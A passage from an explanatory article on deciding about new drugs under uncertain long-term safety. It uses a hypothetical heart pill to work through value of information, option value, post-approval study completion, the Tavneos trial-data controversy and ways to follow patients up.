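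The same test is worth 100 events per million to high-risk users, who lose less by taking a harmful pill, and 98 to low-risk users, who would otherwise refuse the pill. Information is worth most when the options have nearly equal expected outcomes.

Real studies can do nearly as well as a perfect test. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 users through their third year, and about 5 would develop cancer that year even without the pill. If the pill is harmful, the researchers should expect 15 cases. Ten cases would raise the probability of harm from 2% to 5%, and eleven would raise it to 14%, which is above the 10% at which a middle-risk user should refuse. If users stop when there are eleven or more cases, the study's benefit is about 145 events avoided per million users a year, four-fifths of the benefit of a perfect test. This small study does so well because it lasts until the harm appears,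 and because the example assumes that researchers know the background rate.

### When stopping cannot undo the harm

A patient can stop taking a daily pill but cannot undo a one-time gene therapy. The table compares the heart pill with a hypothetical gene therapy that has the same benefits and risks. It shows the net number of serious events avoided among 1,000 middle-risk people over thirty years, assuming that a study of volunteers settles the question at the end of year three and that stopping the pill ends the extra cancers.

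| Choice | Daily pill | Gene therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat now, never study | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Treat now, study at the same time | 29.3 | 24.4 |
| Wait three years for the study, then treat if safe | 26.5 | 26.5 |

For the pill, treating while studying is best. For the gene therapy, waiting is better because the study's results come too late to help anyone already treated. The difference between 29.3 and 24.4 is the value of being able to stop, which economists call option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described the idea in 1974 for the development of wild land, which is hard to reverse.

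Many drugs fall between the two cases. If the pill's first two years had already started tumours that would appear later, stopping in year three would prevent only some of the cancers, and taking the pill now would have less of an advantage over waiting.

The risk of irreversible harm from a treatment is a reason to wait only if the patient can safely delay, because waiting can also do permanent damage. High-risk people would avoid about 144 events per 1,000 by having the gene therapy at once and 132 by waiting three years, because some would have heart attacks in the meantime. An infant with severe spinal muscular atrophy permanently loses nerve cells every month without treatment, so parents may reasonably accept Zolgensma despite its tumours.

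### Only in research, or approval with research

Health services face the same choice for whole populations. The health economist Karl Claxton and colleagues developed a method for making this choice in work for NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to fund. Besides accepting or rejecting a treatment, a health service can fund it "only in research", for patients who join a study, or grant "approval with research", for everyone eligible while a study continues. The choice depends on whether the treatment looks worthwhile on current evidence, whether approval commits the service to costs it can't recover, whether researchers could still do the study after approval, and whether the study's findings would be worth more than the study costs.

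Approval with research suits middle-risk users of the heart pill. Use only in research suits low-risk users, because the pill does them slightly more harm than good on average but would help them if it proved harmless. It also suits middle-risk users who could take the older drug that prevents 0.9 heart attacks, because they lose nothing on average by taking it while volunteers test the new pill.

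The value of more data also depends on the number of future users. For a million middle-risk users, perfect knowledge is worth 180 events a year. For a disease with 500 patients and the same odds, it is worth one event every eleven years, which alone would hardly justify an expensive study.

Approving a drug can make a placebo-controlled trial impossible, because few people will accept a 50% chance of a placebo once they can get the drug from a doctor. Researchers then have to compare patients whose doctors chose different treatments. In *Real-world evidence for coverage determination of treatments for rare diseases*, Dayer, Drummond and colleagues (2024) describe how German officials required a comparison of Zolgensma with nusinersen, using a patient registry. The study began in February 2022. The manufacturers had to invest much more than they first expected, and the study is open to so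 many biases that it can establish only very large differences. Dayer and colleagues also warn that an insurer that pays for a treatment while evidence accumulates may find it hard to stop paying if the results disappoint.

If regulators approve the heart pill now, a study may never settle whether it causes cancer. If withholding approval would guarantee an answer within three years, approving now is better only if the chance of ever getting an answer after approval is above about 42%. That threshold falls to 24% if withholding approval gives an 80% chance of an answer and patients start the pill after three years if none has come. The case for acting while collecting more data therefore depends on whether companies finish the studies they promise.

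### Do the follow-up studies get done?

The FDA often approves a drug on condition that its maker does further research. Some of these studies are legal requirements and others are commitments the company agrees to. A KFF Health News analysis of FDA data, published in September 2026, found hundreds of studies behind schedule (Hilzenrath, 2026, *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*).

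Other counts look better. According to RAPS, a July 2026 article in *JAMA Network Open* reported that companies had completed 76 of 88 post-approval trials and published most of the results, though they published safety results less often than effectiveness results. RAPS also cites the FDA's own figures for fiscal 2023, which show 70% of open requirements on schedule.

Part of the disagreement comes from an older dispute about whether companies finish the studies they owe after approval. Researchers found that five to six years after study obligations were set in 2009 and 2010, companies had completed 54% and had not started 20%. RAPS reports that FDA officials objected to mixing requirements with commitments and to ignoring justified delays, and said that 88% of requirements were on schedule. Both findings can be true because a study can be on schedule and still be years from finishing.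 For patients deciding now, the completion rate matters more. If the heart pill's study had a 54% chance of producing an answer, and the answer came after six years instead of three, approval with research would avoid 26.7 events per 1,000 over thirty years, almost the same as the 26.5 avoided by waiting.

The FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* covers 1,553 drug obligations that were open in September 2007. By the end of 2024, companies had fulfilled 1,119, and 28 were still open. The FDA had released companies from the other 406, which it does when a study is no longer feasible or useful. The agency counts 98% of the obligations as closed, but about a quarter of the promised studies never produced the evidence it originally wanted.

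Confirmatory trials for accelerated approvals have had similar delays. NPR's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track* found that 42% of outstanding trials had either started more than a year after approval or not started. A later law gave the FDA more power to get these trials started and to rescind approvals, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why journalists should scrutinize the FDA's accelerated drug approval process*.

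Companies have reasons to be slow with follow-up studies. American drugs typically have less than 14 years on the market before generic competition, so an unfavorable result in year nine comes too late to affect most sales. When no studies are required, companies mostly look beyond the approved use. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* (Skydel, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues, 2019) covers 37 drugs that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2012 without requiring new clinical studies. Companies ran 600 further trials of these drugs, but only 72 (12%) tested just the original use, while 363 tested the drug in other diseases. The median trial had 44 participants, and nearly two-thirds of the trials had no comparison group. Such trials help a company widen its market but provide little evidence about late harms to existing patients.

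### Tavneos

Tavneos (avacopan) treats ANCA-associated vasculitis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks small blood vessels. The FDA approved it in October 2021 based on one main year-long trial of 331 people, although the agency's primary review team had advised against approval. Because the safety data were limited, the FDA required the maker to run another study, partly to measure the known risk of liver damage. According to the agency's notice in the Federal Register (2026), the company had enrolled 21 of the planned 300 patients by its latest annual report.

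Meanwhile, doctors and patients were reporting liver injuries. By October 2024 the FDA had identified 76 cases that the drug had possibly or probably caused. Of these patients, 54 were hospitalised and 8 died. Biopsies in seven cases confirmed vanishing bile duct syndrome, in which the liver's bile ducts are progressively destroyed. Nobody had expected this harm when the drug was approved. In March 2026 the FDA warned that the syndrome can cause permanent liver damage.

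In April 2026 the FDA proposed to withdraw approval, but mainly for a different reason. The trial's first analysis had not found a significant benefit (p = 0.10). Two of the developer's employees, who could see which patients had taken the drug, then picked nine patients to have their remission status judged again. The reviewer, who did not know who had taken what, changed five patients on Tavneos to "sustained remission", and the p-value fell to 0.013. The developer sent the FDA only the second analysis. The agency calls this manipulation and now sees no demonstrated benefit to weigh against the liver injuries. Amgen (2026), which bought the developer in 2022, strongly disagrees with the proposal and has told the FDA that the new judgements corrected errors. It was still selling Tavneos in the United States in July.

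The European Union revoked its authorisation of Tavneos in August, Kansteiner (2026) reports in *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*. Canada is also removing the drug from sale.

The overdue study would have helped with both problems, since the company had also agreed to measure effectiveness in it. The FDA instead learned about the altered data from an expert's report in a shareholder lawsuit, more than three years after approval. But even a finished study might have missed the bile duct syndrome. If the syndrome affects 1 user in 1,000, a study with 300 patients on the drug has a 26% chance of including at least one case. The voluntary reports revealed the syndrome, but they can't show how common it is.

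### Today's patients and tomorrow's

Patients who are ill now may accept great uncertainty because they cannot wait. Future patients would prefer the regulator to insist on better evidence, since they will have to rely on whatever it approves. Early approval helps current patients but may leave future patients with a drug that nobody ever properly tests.

For the heart pill, the conflict between the interests of present and future patients is mild. Suppose its company continues the original trial until the end of the third year instead of giving everyone the pill after six months. Among the 3,000 middle-risk people on placebo, about seven or eight would have a heart attack that the pill would have prevented. But the trial would almost certainly show whether the pill causes cancer, because if it does, about 45 people in the treated group would develop cancer that year, compared with 15 on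 placebo. The people on placebo would benefit too, since they would know whether the pill was safe before taking it for decades.

A person dying of cancer can't expect to benefit from trial results that are three years away, so asking that person to accept a placebo is asking for a sacrifice to help future patients. Researchers can reduce the sacrifice by comparing the new drug with the best existing treatment, assigning more people to the new drug, or letting patients switch to it when their disease worsens, although switching makes it harder to tell whether the drug extends life. Regulators can also let patients take unapproved drugs outside trials without changing the standard for approval.

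Leaving the choice to the patient doesn't remove the conflict. Patients can weigh only the evidence that exists, and no single patient can make a company produce more. Later users learn from the risks that early users take. It seems fair to ask early users, in return for early access, to let researchers record what happens to them, and to ask the company to do the recording.

### What each kind of follow-up misses

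A disease registry collects information for years on people who have a particular disease or receive a particular treatment. It suits rare diseases because it can also show how patients fare without the new treatment. Dayer and colleagues point out that people who enrol may be sicker, healthier or more careful about taking their medicines than those who don't. Registries tend to leave out people who can't reach a clinic, have given up on treatment, or died before they could enrol. Registry data may therefore omit harms that kill quickly or drive patients away from their doctors.

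Researchers can use health records and insurance claims to compare millions of users with similar people who take something else. This is the best way to find rare harms that send people to hospital. It is poor at finding low mood, tiredness and other problems that doctors don't write down, and researchers can lose track of Americans who change insurers. When a common illness is slightly more frequent among users, it is hard to tell whether the increase comes from the drug or from other differences between users and non-users.

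A company can extend a trial by offering every participant the drug once the randomised part ends. The records are usually good, but the comparison group is gone and people whom the drug made ill have often dropped out, so these extensions tend to understate side effects. Researchers do better to keep comparing the original groups and trace everyone, including those who stopped, through death and cancer registers. Even then, the comparison weakens as people on placebo start the drug. If half of them do, the difference between the groups halves, and detecting it takes about four times as many participants.

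The FDA's 2020 guidance recommends fifteen years of follow-up for gene therapies that insert themselves into a patient's DNA or edit it, so a child treated at one would be followed until sixteen. After the first five years, a yearly phone call or questionnaire can be enough. For therapies that use adeno-associated viruses, such as Zolgensma, the guidance recommends up to five years, which now looks short. If 5% of participants drop out of a study each year, fewer than half remain after fifteen years. These studies also rarely have a comparison group, so they can reveal an unusual cancer containing the therapy's DNA much more easily than a modest rise in ordinary cancers.

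Regulators rely on reports of suspected harm to fill some of these gaps, but even mandatory reports can be late or incomplete. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people*, reports that researchers found at least 12,000 harmful events missing from the FDA's count for medical devices. The agency had allowed some companies to send incomplete, inaccurate or delayed information.

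### Rules for one patient

Public Citizen, an American consumer group, advises people not to take a drug until it has been on the market for seven years, unless it is a rare breakthrough with a documented advantage over older drugs. The rule draws on the finding that half of new boxed warnings and withdrawals come within seven years, though later counts suggest that many take longer.

The rule gives mixed results for the heart pill. Over seven years, high-risk people who wait lose the chance to avoid 34 serious events per 1,000, and middle-risk people lose the chance to avoid 6. Low-risk people do slightly better by waiting. The exception for breakthroughs would cover the high-risk group if no older drug worked as well. The FDA can designate a drug a "breakthrough therapy" on preliminary evidence, so patients should look for a documented advantage rather than rely on that label.

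Seven years is also an arbitrary period. It is longer than necessary if a good study produces results after three years, and too short to detect a cancer that takes fifteen to appear. Years on the market matter less than how many people have taken the drug for a long time and whether anyone has followed their health. The rule works only because most people ignore it, since a drug that nobody took for seven years would be no better understood afterward.

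Preferring an older relative of a new drug makes more sense when the two work about equally well and the older drug's known harms are small. If the older heart drug, which prevents 0.9 heart attacks per 1,000 users a year, also causes 0.5 serious bleeds, its net benefit falls to 0.4, and the new pill is the better choice despite the uncertainty about cancer. Nor should this preference keep someone on a drug that isn't working.

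Anyone who starts a new drug can agree with the doctor beforehand on what to check and when to stop. For the heart pill, that could mean a cholesterol test after three months, to see whether it is working, and regular liver tests. They could also set a date to review the evidence, such as when the follow-up study's results are due. A middle-risk user could decide now to stop if the estimated chance of a late cancer rises above 10%. Deciding early helps because people who feel well rarely have a reason to reconsider. Monitoring protects against harms that a test can detect while they are still reversible, but much less against a cancer that no test finds early.

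Health Canada's *TAVNEOS (avacopan)* contains a plan of this kind for a drug already in use. Under the plan, doctors should start no new patients on the drug, contact existing patients to discuss alternatives, and keep testing the livers of those who stay on it until supplies end on 22 May 2027. The plan also specifies which liver injuries require a patient to stop the drug permanently.
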